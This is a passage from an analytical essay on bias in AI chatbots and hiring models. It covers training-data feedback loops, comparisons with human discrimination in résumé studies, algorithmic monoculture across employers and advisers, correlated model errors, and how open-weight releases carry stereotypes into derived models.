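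Mitchell and Oswald were also sceptics in the dispute over the association test, so their choice of question is no surprise. Their conditions are still useful for thinking about chatbots. Developers replace their models within months, and a new model's bias may be smaller or point the other way, so it is far from certain that a bias would stay constant for decades. At any one time, however, the bias could be unusually uniform. If most managers in a company draft their reviews with the same chatbot, all the reviews could describe women's achievements slightly less warmly, whereas the managers' own prejudices would vary.

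### Feedback into training data

Feedback differs from the other mechanisms because it could make each answer more biased as the audience grows. People publish text they wrote with a chatbot, and developers collect it and use it to train the next model. A more popular chatbot contributes a larger share of the training data.

A toy model gives an idea of the size. Let B be the bias in text that people write unaided, s the share of training text that comes from chatbots, and g the factor by which training magnifies any bias in that text. If b is the current model's bias, then

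bias of the next model = (1 − s) × B + s × g × b.

After many rounds, the bias settles at B × (1 − s) / (1 − s × g), as long as s × g is below 1. If g is 1.2, the settled bias is 9% above the human level when chatbots write 30% of the text, and 43% above when they write 60%. If g is exactly 1, the bias does not rise, however much text the chatbots write. If s × g reaches 1, the bias keeps growing until something outside the model stops it.

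So the result depends almost entirely on g, and there is limited evidence about its value. Glickman and Sharot's image program turned a 3-point bias in people's answers into a 15-point one, which would make g equal to 5, but with more accurate training data g was about 1. Developers also intervene between rounds. If post-training cut bias as much as it did on the tasks Eloundou and colleagues selected, g could fall well below 1. A popular chatbot would then dilute the bias in the next round's training data.

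### How biased are people?

The best figures on human bias come from hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to about 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Résumés with white-sounding names got one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got one for every 15. These are rates of about 10% and 6.7%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The gap was about the same across occupations, industries and sizes of employer, and employers who advertised themselves as "equal opportunity" discriminated as much as the others.

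A later and larger experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022) found a smaller average gap. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, report it as 2.1%, probably meaning percentage points. They stress that some employers discriminated far more than others. The two experiments covered different employers, so the drop from 3.3 to 2.1 does not prove that discrimination declined.

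These figures are close to the gaps of one to three percentage points in An and colleagues' résumé study of language models. But a 3-point gap is 30% of a 10% callback rate and only 6% of a 50% chance of selection, so similar gaps in points can mean very different disadvantages.

Ratios have the opposite problem. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names removed, and counted everyone at or above the median score as selected. For each model, they divided the selection rate of the racial group selected least often by that of the group selected most often, and got ratios from 0.64 to 0.81. The same ratio for the employers in Boston and Chicago is 0.67, near the bottom of the models' range.

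That comparison is weak. The employers called back about a tenth of applicants, while the models selected at least half (GPT-4o picked about 68%), and the same bias produces a lower ratio when fewer people are selected. In the promotion example, where gender explained 1% of the variation in ratings, the ratio is 0.70 if the company takes the top tenth and 0.85 if it takes the top half. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned names at random, whereas Anzenberg and colleagues scored real people whose experience differed, so part of their gap may reflect qualifications. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and the best result in their study, 0.957, was for the company's own product. If that figure is right, an employer choosing between the two kinds of software would add bias by picking a general-purpose model, even if that model was fairer than a human recruiter.

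Only a test that gives people and models the same task can settle which is more biased. In the closest examples so far, the models did no better than people. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters who searched alone contacted a more balanced group of women and men than the AI's top picks. In the American shortlisting experiment, participants without an AI showed no significant racial preference, while the three models whose bias the researchers copied clearly had one. But volunteers who know they are in a study may show less bias than busy employers, and neither example involved a chatbot giving advice.

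For advice, even b₀, the bias of human advisers, is missing. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* implies a comparison with people, but the article describes only Eloundou and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT's answers under different names. They did not ask people to write stories for Ashley and Anthony. An experiment with human advisers would be easy to run. Researchers could send them a few thousand requests under swapped names, have raters judge the answers without seeing the names, and subtract reversed stereotypes as Eloundou and colleagues did. This would provide b₀ for the formula, but e₀ would still need an experiment on how people respond to the advice.

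### Can a biased chatbot reduce the total?

A biased model can, in principle, reduce total harm if it replaces decisions that are more biased. Suppose that Black applicants send a million applications to employers who behave like those in Boston and Chicago. With a callback rate of 6.7% instead of the 10% for white applicants, they miss about 33,000 callbacks. If every employer switched to a screening model with half the gap, they would miss about 17,000. A critic could truthfully say that Black applicants lost 17,000 callbacks compared with unbiased screening, and the model's developer that they gained about as many compared with the employers' earlier decisions.

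Some people object that no one should have to accept a model's bias just because recruiters are more biased. The 17,000 applicants do have a legitimate complaint, and it matters morally that a company could have found and fixed the fault. That is a good reason to improve the model, but a weak reason to prefer recruiters in the meantime, because they would wrong twice as many people, who would also have a legitimate complaint.

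More seriously, the model may add biases of its own. Bone and colleagues gave ten open-weight models pairs of job candidates and asked which one to call back. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. An employer who adopted such a model to treat Black applicants more fairly might treat people over 45 worse. Whether total bias fell would depend on how the employer had treated older applicants before, and on how one weighs the harm to each group.

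The variation in bias between employers matters as well as the average. Discrimination was so uneven in Kline and colleagues' experiment that a Black applicant who found the fairer employers could largely escape it. If all employers used one model with the average bias, the total discrimination would be the same, but no employer would be fairer than the rest. This is why Bone and colleagues describe the move to similar models as a new pattern of exclusion rather than a continuation of the old one.

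Even an unbiased chatbot could widen a gap between groups, because other people respond to what it produces. According to the research centre J-PAL's summary of Bertrand and Mullainathan's results, better résumés earned 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded White, but not significantly more when it sounded Black. A chatbot can't add years of experience, but it can improve how a résumé presents them. If employers still react as they did in 2001, applicants with White-sounding names would benefit more from equally good help than applicants with Black-sounding names.

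## Is it worse when everyone consults the same few models?

If every employer uses the same model, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. But someone else gets each job, so the number of people out of work need not rise. Personal advice is different, because a chatbot can discourage Mary from studying engineering without encouraging anyone else to. Reliance on the same few models can therefore leave more people with nothing but biased advice, though this affects only people who would otherwise have found a source that disagreed.

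### Ten employers and one model

The term algorithmic monoculture comes from farming. If every field in a region holds the same variety of wheat, a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. Creel and Hellman (2022) worry that people applying for jobs or loans could similarly face systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker they approach rejects them. Hedden and Raghavan retell a case from O'Neil's book, in which Kyle Behm applied for one job after another without success and eventually learned that all the employers were using the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

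Suppose that ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same model, the chance is 50%. The table adds two cases in between, calculated on the assumption that different models err independently.

| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject an applicant |
|---|---|
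| Each decides independently | 0.1% |
| Five share a model and five decide independently | 1.6% |
| Five use one model and five use another | 25% |
| All ten share a model | 50% |

The average applicant gets five acceptances in every row. Sharing a model changes only how the acceptances are spread. In the last row, half the applicants get ten and the other half get none.

But different models may not err independently. In 2022 Bommasani, Creel and others studied the idea that models sharing components, such as training data, tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. If so, employers who buy different products could still create a monoculture.

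### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models share many of their mistakes, at least on exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Accurate models agree whenever they are both right, so the researchers compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, and checked whether they picked the same wrong answer.

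On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they guessed at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options. Random wrong guesses would have matched about 13% of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time.

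Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but checking one model's answer against another's may be less likely to reveal those that remain.

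The researchers also had 20 language models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which every firm advertised the same job and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mixture of the language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Using a variety of models therefore prevented most of the exclusion in this simulation, but still shut out far more applicants than random choice would. Some of those rejections may be justified, because some résumés were a poor fit for the job and any competent recruiter would have passed over them.

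### How much agreement is too much?

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of how often they would agree if nothing linked them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the choice of baseline can decide the result. A simple baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two models answer correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that they are both right or both wrong is

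p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

Two models that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions if their errors were independent. Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and each model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 50% right. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, but they will agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, which averages 66%. The extra eight points look like monoculture, although the models are independent on every question.

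When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement in the Helm data shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the adjustment also accounts for especially tempting wrong answers. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues, so the study by Jo and colleagues is partly a correction from within the same research group.

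The researchers point out a weakness in this correction. Nobody knows how difficult a question is for language models in general, so they had to estimate it from the models' mistakes. When they included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, because any mistake that all of those models shared made the question look hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the Helm data cannot settle whether its models form a monoculture. In the Hugging Face data, models clustered by maker, and strengths in particular subjects could not explain the clustering, so the researchers think that some monoculture is real there. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

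The adjustment can hide how widely chatbots share a stereotype. If every chatbot assumes that the nurse in a story is a woman, the adjusted baseline will count the question as difficult and show little or no excess agreement, even though users will meet the same stereotype whichever chatbot they use. The adjusted measure is useful for finding out whether shared training caused the agreement. The raw rate at which different chatbots give the biased answer is a better measure of whether users can escape the bias.

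### Language models as recruiters

Bone and colleagues tested whether shared biases shut out some groups more than others. They created 760 pairs of job candidates across 76 occupations, then made eight versions of one candidate in each pair by changing only the name and graduation date, to signal race, gender and age. Ten open-weight models chose between the two candidates 20 times for each version. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time.

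Among base models, 5.6% of candidates were excluded by this definition. After post-training, the figure was 17.3%.

A higher exclusion rate can mean better judgement. If the ten models had tossed a coin for every choice, they would have excluded only about 0.2% of candidates, whereas ten perfect recruiters would have excluded about half, because they would all have picked the better candidate in every pair. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to better judgement, since post-trained models paid more attention to qualifications. With the effects of race, gender and age averaged out, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38. The correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

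The differences between groups are harder to defend, because every group had the same qualifications. After post-training, exclusion ranged from 12.2% for the least affected combination of race, gender and age to 21.7% for the most affected. Age accounted for most of the spread. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for older candidates, whose graduation dates implied ages from 45 to 58, and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35.

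After post-training, this inequality was larger in absolute terms but smaller in relative terms. Among base models, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3%, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. After post-training, the gap was 9.5 points. But the most affected group went from being nearly three times as likely to be excluded as the least affected group to less than twice as likely.

The study tested language models like those that chatbots run on, but not the ones behind the most popular chatbots. It used models small enough to run on a single chip and gave them short profiles instead of full résumés. No real employer acted on the models' choices.

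### Four million real applications

The best evidence from real hiring comes from older software that did not use chatbots. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with online games measuring traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The records cover 4.2 million applications that about 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

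For a typical job, pymetrics trained a model to identify applicants who played its games like the employer's current staff. It kept each person's results for up to 330 days, so someone who applied for several jobs in that time was assessed on the same performance each time. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

Of the people who applied for four posts, 10% were recommended for none. If every post had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The study's best-known result is that 4% of those who applied for exactly ten posts were rejected by all of them, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. Most applicants (84%) applied for a single post, so they could not be rejected by several.

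Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants, as if each person had applied everywhere, which would be impossible to test with human recruiters. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic version, people applied only for posts that other applicants had tried for alongside the ones they had chosen. With the shared vendor, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

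It is less clear how much of this the software caused. The researchers compared it with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But Kline's team had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged separately would reject a weak applicant more often than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot separate shared errors from shared good judgement.

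### Why the number of jobs matters

The table of ten employers rests on the unrealistic assumption that each one rejects half of the applicants and stops there. With a shared model, the favoured half would each receive ten offers but could accept only one. The employers they turned down would still have vacancies and would go further down the list.

Hedden and Raghavan base their reply on this point. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. We know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share one ranking, C comes last in two of the six possible orders, and so goes without a job a third of the time.

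If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. C can miss out in two ways:

- The first firm puts A at the top, which happens in two of its six orders, and the second firm ranks B above C, which happens in three of its six. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.
- The first firm puts B at the top, and the second firm ranks A above C. That makes another 6.

C goes without a job in 12 of the 36 combinations, again a third. With separate algorithms, C gets a job if either firm ranks them first, but can miss out even if neither firm ranks them last. If the first firm's order is A, C, B and the second firm's is B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, and C, the second choice of both, gets no job.

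A shared algorithm could still shut out a whole group, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general rule about whether sharing makes this more likely. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to leave that group without jobs, while separate ones might give each group a chance somewhere. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones occasionally could by bad luck. These results concern total exclusion, and few people expect bias to leave every worker over 45 unemployed. The more realistic fear is that older workers will make up a larger share of the unemployed, which depends more on how biased the algorithms are, and whether they are biased against the same groups, than on how many there are.

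Creel has also argued that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to it if an easy alternative, such as random selection, would spread the chances more widely. Hedden and Raghavan answer that spreading chances more widely is not always fairer. If two candidates' merits would justify chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one for certain is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. Their answer holds when the algorithm has identified the stronger candidate, but if a stereotype led it to rank the weaker one first, tossing a coin would be fairer.

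Sharing a model can even help applicants. When all firms rank people the same way, someone who gets one offer tends to get many and can pick the best. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, successful applicants ended up with employers they liked more when every firm used the same language model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

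Another advantage, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, is that a single algorithm is easier to inspect. Its ranking directly explains who got a job, whereas separate algorithms interact with one another and with the order in which firms hire. The pymetrics records partly support this, since nobody could have rerun the decisions of 156 personnel departments. But what an inspection finds also depends on who does it and how. Researchers at pymetrics pooled all applications and found no racial gap large enough to attract regulators' attention. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data fell short of the American 80% standard for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people.

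If the number of jobs is fixed, the reply to the exclusion worry is convincing about how many people end up jobless. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real markets are messier. For example, if many firms pursue the same few candidates, some searches may fail and leave posts empty. Their argument also does little to justify how Kyle Behm was treated. Somebody else may have got each job he wanted, but the algorithm would still have turned him down for a bad reason.

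### What a shared model fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, which is that a shared algorithm wastes information. Raghavan had helped develop this objection in a model he published with Jon Kleinberg in 2021, in which two firms hire one after the other. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate than either recruiter. Each does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but together they may hire worse people than if both had used their recruiters. This can happen because the second firm, when it also uses the algorithm, takes the next name from the same list, including any errors, instead of adding a fresh judgement.

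*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that this loss is limited: when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best total any combination of sources could achieve. The proof assumes every source is more likely than not to rank the better of two candidates first.

A strongly biased model can violate that condition, for instance by regularly ranking women below weaker male candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as violations get worse, and that in the extreme the loss has no limit. The guarantee also covers only what employers gain, so a market could meet it and still treat women unfairly.

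In principle, an employer could recover the lost information by averaging many algorithms into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, the averaged algorithm did better than separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one, because every decision drew on all the firms' information. They doubt this is practical, since combining the judgements of human recruiters would mean asking all of them about every candidate.

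The objection they find perhaps the most compelling is that when everyone uses the same system, the experiments that would reveal its mistakes may never happen. Suppose that the first few recruiters on a hiring website scroll past a good candidate. The site treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing the profile, so nobody discovers the mistake. If recruiters used several unconnected sites, the candidate would be more likely to get another chance on one of them.

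To test the idea, Hedden and Raghavan simulated people who choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever has the better record so far. When everyone sees the same record, early bad luck can make them all abandon the better option for good. Society as a whole is more likely to identify the better option if people are split into groups that keep separate records. The problem is more limited in hiring, because firms cannot all employ the same favourite and have to try other people.

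### Does the reply carry over to personal advice?

Any number of people can receive encouragement, so the argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to it. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply is weaker in such cases. Their example is film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. They expect competition to soften the effect, because few people would watch the later ceremonies if they already knew who would win. Personal advice lacks that pressure to differ. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request wants the right figure, and gains nothing if it differs from what the chatbot told everyone else.

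Suppose Mary consults ten advisers about engineering, instead of applying to the ten employers, and each adviser discourages half of the women who ask. If the advisers judge independently, the chance that all ten discourage her is 0.1%. If they all rely on one model, it is 50%. Employers with vacancies would correct this by moving down their list of applicants, but nothing similar leads advisers to encourage more women.

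However, hardly anyone asks ten advisers. A woman who asks only one has a 50% chance of being discouraged, whether the advisers are independent or identical. If she asks two, the chance that both discourage her is 25% when they are independent and 50% when they are identical. So a monoculture does no extra harm to people who ask once and act on the answer, but it hurts those who seek a second opinion, because that opinion is worth less than they think.

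A later stage can still have a fixed number of places, as engineering courses do. If discouraged women do not apply, other people will fill those places, and the country may train as many engineers as before, but with fewer women among them. Unlike a rejected applicant, Mary never enters the competition, so no admissions office can move down its list to her. Salary advice has no such limit, and a model could tell every woman who consults it to ask for too little.

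### Would a second chatbot say something different?

A second opinion from another chatbot is less useful the more alike the two chatbots' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

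Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asking the same chatbot again added little variety, because a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate how much models share ideas. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if they have nothing else in common. When the researchers looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

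The original study's most memorable example was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also got more varied answers by changing the prompt, which suggests that the models can produce other metaphors but tend not to give them first.

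Neither study asked people to answer the same requests, and many people might also think of a river. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

Two chatbots could describe engineering in nearly the same words and still differ in how often they recommend it to women, so similar prose does not prove a shared stereotype. The closest evidence on shared bias is again from hiring. All ten post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger candidates, but the estimated penalty for being older ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. If career advice follows the same pattern, an older worker who tries a second model will probably find the same bias, though it could be ten times weaker or stronger.

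Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much it helps to check a factual answer with a second chatbot. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave different answers about 40% of the time, which would alert a user to a problem. In the other 60%, the matching answer would have seemed to confirm the mistake. Two assistants receive about 80% of Americans' prompts, so many people who try another chatbot will be moving from one of those two to the other.

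Models can be more varied without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that, for many tasks, developers could build several equally accurate models that give conflicting results for the same person. The usual training methods often don't produce that variety unless developers aim for it.

The objection about missing experiments is stronger for advice than for hiring, because a million students can all follow the same suggestion, while firms have to try people other than their first choice. Hedden and Raghavan say that when everyone is free to choose the same option, their result gives a strong reason to prefer separate sources. If a popular chatbot rarely suggests welding to women, for example, few of them will try it. There will then be few successful female welders to write about their work, and later models will have little text that could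 correct that bias.

This would require people to follow the chatbot's recommendations very closely, though. Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared system can still learn enough if people's tastes differ sufficiently or if some people ignore its recommendations. Women who become welders because a relative has a workshop, or because they dislike office work, provide the missing evidence whatever the chatbot suggests.

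## Does releasing a model's weights spread its biases or help to correct them?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can build products that repeat the model's stereotypes without the company knowing, or they can find those stereotypes and remove them with further training. Both happen, and nobody has measured which happens more. It is also hard to tell how much release changes the total harm, because many people who use an open-weight model would otherwise have used a closed one with its own biases.

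### How a published model ends up in other products

Suppose Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, publishes a new model in its Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A volunteer stores each weight less precisely to make a smaller copy that can run on a laptop. A software company trains that copy further on a few thousand job advertisements and sells the result to employers as a writing assistant under its own brand. A recruiter who uses the assistant and a job seeker who reads advertisements written with it can't easily tell that it began as Qwen, and Alibaba doesn't know about either of them.

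Further training often either adjusts the model's own weights, which is called fine-tuning, or leaves them unchanged and adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, which takes much less computation. Hugging Face counted 134,553 models derived from Qwen, and 70% of them were adapters. A model with an adapter still contains everything the original learned, including stereotypes, though the adapter may change how much of it appears in the answers.

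Many of these products have little to do with people. Xinhua's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), a report on Chinese open models, describes a product that the screen manufacturer BOE built on an open model for its factories, where a prejudice about nurses would do no harm. It also describes Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that developers in Singapore built on Qwen. A stereotype matters much more in Sea-Lion, because people converse with the model.

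There can be several steps between the original model and the product. Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to run or train, is the third-largest source of derived models after Qwen and Google, according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Tracing a model's origins depends largely on a label naming its parent. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, but more than 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its labels. A company that sells a finished product doesn't have to upload or label anything.

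### Why downloads do not count people

Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derived models. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion downloads that year and about half the number of derived models that Alibaba claimed. Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, which may account for some of the difference in downloads.

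The table combines Hugging Face's figures with two other counts. The 2026 downloads for Google and Meta come from *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The other developers' downloads come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models.

| Developer and main open family | Downloads | Derived models on Hugging Face |
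|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million, 2026 to August | 151,448 |
| Google (Gemma) | 418 million, 2026 to August | 82,506 |
| Meta (Llama) | 227 million, 2026 to August | about 58,000 |
| DeepSeek | 118 million, July 2025 to spring 2026 | not given |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | 79 million, July 2025 to spring 2026 | 16,596 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 11.7 million for Kimi K2.5 alone, to May 2026 | not given |

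The download figures cover different periods, so the only valid comparisons are among the top three and between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. Some of the derived models have nothing to do with chatbots. OpenAI's total, for example, covers 30 of its models, most of them outside the gpt-oss family.

These figures count downloads, not people. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A company whose automatic tests fetch a model 100 times a day adds 36,500 downloads a year without anyone reading the output, while a bank that downloads the same model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds one. Xinhua cites a Chinese ministry's total of more than 10 billion downloads for the country's open models, which exceeds the world's population.

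Automatic requests inflate download counts most for small models, which need little computing power and are convenient for testing software. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The most downloaded model on their list in May 2026 was a Qwen model with 207 million downloads and only 2 billion parameters. Few people would choose a model that small as their main source of career advice.

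Even the download counts are inconsistent. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put downloads of two versions of Llama, 3.1 and 3.2, at more than 500 million in 2025, but Lambert and Brand, who removed unexplained spikes from the older data, give 476 million for all versions of Llama from late 2023 to March 2026. Praas and colleagues used the public dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). That study describes the dashboard's data as less precise than the internal data it used, from which Hugging Face had removed duplicate requests.

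The amount of text that models process is a better sign of real use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026, according to Xinhua. Alphabet's models process 32 billion tokens a minute for connected software, or about 323 trillion a week. So Chinese models, many of them open, handled more than a third as much text on this one service as Alphabet's models did for all connected software. Much of that text may be program code, so we still can't tell from these totals how many people received advice.

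### Can old biases outlive the model?

A developer that finds a stereotype in an open model can publish a better version, but cannot make anyone switch to it. TNW reports that the Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Such limits could stop new releases from reaching other countries, but would not delete the copies already there. A hospital that depends on one of those copies could keep using it, which is reassuring but also worrying if the copy is biased.

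Developers clearly still build new models from some old ones. Meta published few models in the year to March 2026, yet in February its models were still the basis of 11% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data. Llama 2, released in 2023, is also on their lists of the most downloaded models, with 31 million downloads for its smallest version. But those are lifetime totals, which favour old models and don't show that anyone still uses Llama 2.

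Other evidence suggests that most models fall out of use quickly. The share of open-model text on OpenRouter that Meta's Llama models processed fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Those figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so Llama may have kept some users. According to Hugging Face, research by Choksi and colleagues found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. A model's bias could therefore persist in a few neglected products long after most developers have switched to other models.

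Releasing a model's weights can also undo a correction its developer has made. Companies often publish a base model alongside the post-trained version. In Lambert and Brand's May 2026 data, the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had 42.3 million downloads and the post-trained version had 42.0 million. If post-training reduced Llama's biases as much as it reduced bias in OpenAI's name-swap tests, a product built on the base model could start with several times as much bias as one built on the post-trained version. But the product's developer would normally do some post-training too, which could remove part of that bias.

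### Do derived models inherit stereotypes?

A shrunken copy gets no new training, so it will probably keep most of the original's stereotypes. Further training makes it harder to predict how much will carry over. Steed and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this on an older kind of language model that sorts text into categories. They reduced the stereotypes in the original model, then fine-tuned it for two tasks, including recognising people's occupations from their biographies. Reducing the stereotypes beforehand did little to make the finished systems fairer. Differences between groups depended more on the fine-tuning data.

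Given that result, a small company cannot assume that a fair original model will make its product fair, because its own fine-tuning examples may bring the bias back. A biased original also does not always produce an equally biased product. But the original model still mattered, since simple changes to the fine-tuning data were not enough to remove the bias. A chatbot probably inherits more from its original model than these systems did, because it writes whole answers and draws on far more of what the original learned.

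Some models are derived from two others. Lambert and Brand's lists include a DeepSeek model built on Qwen and another built on Llama, both of which DeepSeek trained on answers written by its own, larger model. If one of them steers women towards nursing, the stereotype could come from the model it was built on, from the larger model's answers, or from both. Comparing it with each of those two models would help to identify the source.

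Nobody has run a name-swap test on a popular open chatbot model and a large sample of its derivatives. Without one, we can't assume that Qwen's 151,448 derivatives share its rate of bias, especially as many of them are used for tasks where a stereotype couldn't affect the output.

### Who tests the copies?

OpenAI could search real conversations for bias because they all passed through its servers. The developer of an open model cannot see what people ask the copies, so the company that builds a product on the model has to do the testing. There is reason to doubt that it will, because a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi review, found that sellers of hiring software often had little evidence for their claims to have reduced bias.

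Small companies also have too few cases to notice a small bias in their own records. Suppose a model recommends 53% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a company would need results for about 4,400 men and 4,400 women. A company with 200 applicants a year would take about 44 years to collect that many.

But it could find the gap by running the model on invented applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi did this with six open-weight models that run on ordinary computers, using 40 artificial job advertisements to test for gender bias and 20 pairs of advertisements to test for racial bias. They suggest that employers check the wording of each advertisement, run the model with candidates who differ only in gender or race, and flag any result that falls short of the American 80% standard. An employer that uses a closed model can do much the same by paying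 for access, so the test doesn't require open weights. Small employers mostly lack a reason to run it, or someone who knows how.

### UNESCO's comparison of open and closed models

The best-known evidence that open models are more biased comes from *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), a study by IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, and UNESCO's headquarters. The researchers tested two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and GPT-3.5, the closed model that then powered the free version of ChatGPT. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, they examined which words the models associated with each gender, how favourably the models described people, and how varied their texts about different genders and cultures were.

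All three models showed bias against women. Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024), much of which is copied from UNESCO's announcement, reports that the models linked women's names with "home" and "children" and men's with "salary" and "career". Llama 2 described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Its stories about boys and men were full of words such as "treasure", "woods" and "adventurous", while those about women tended to use "garden", "gentle" and "husband".

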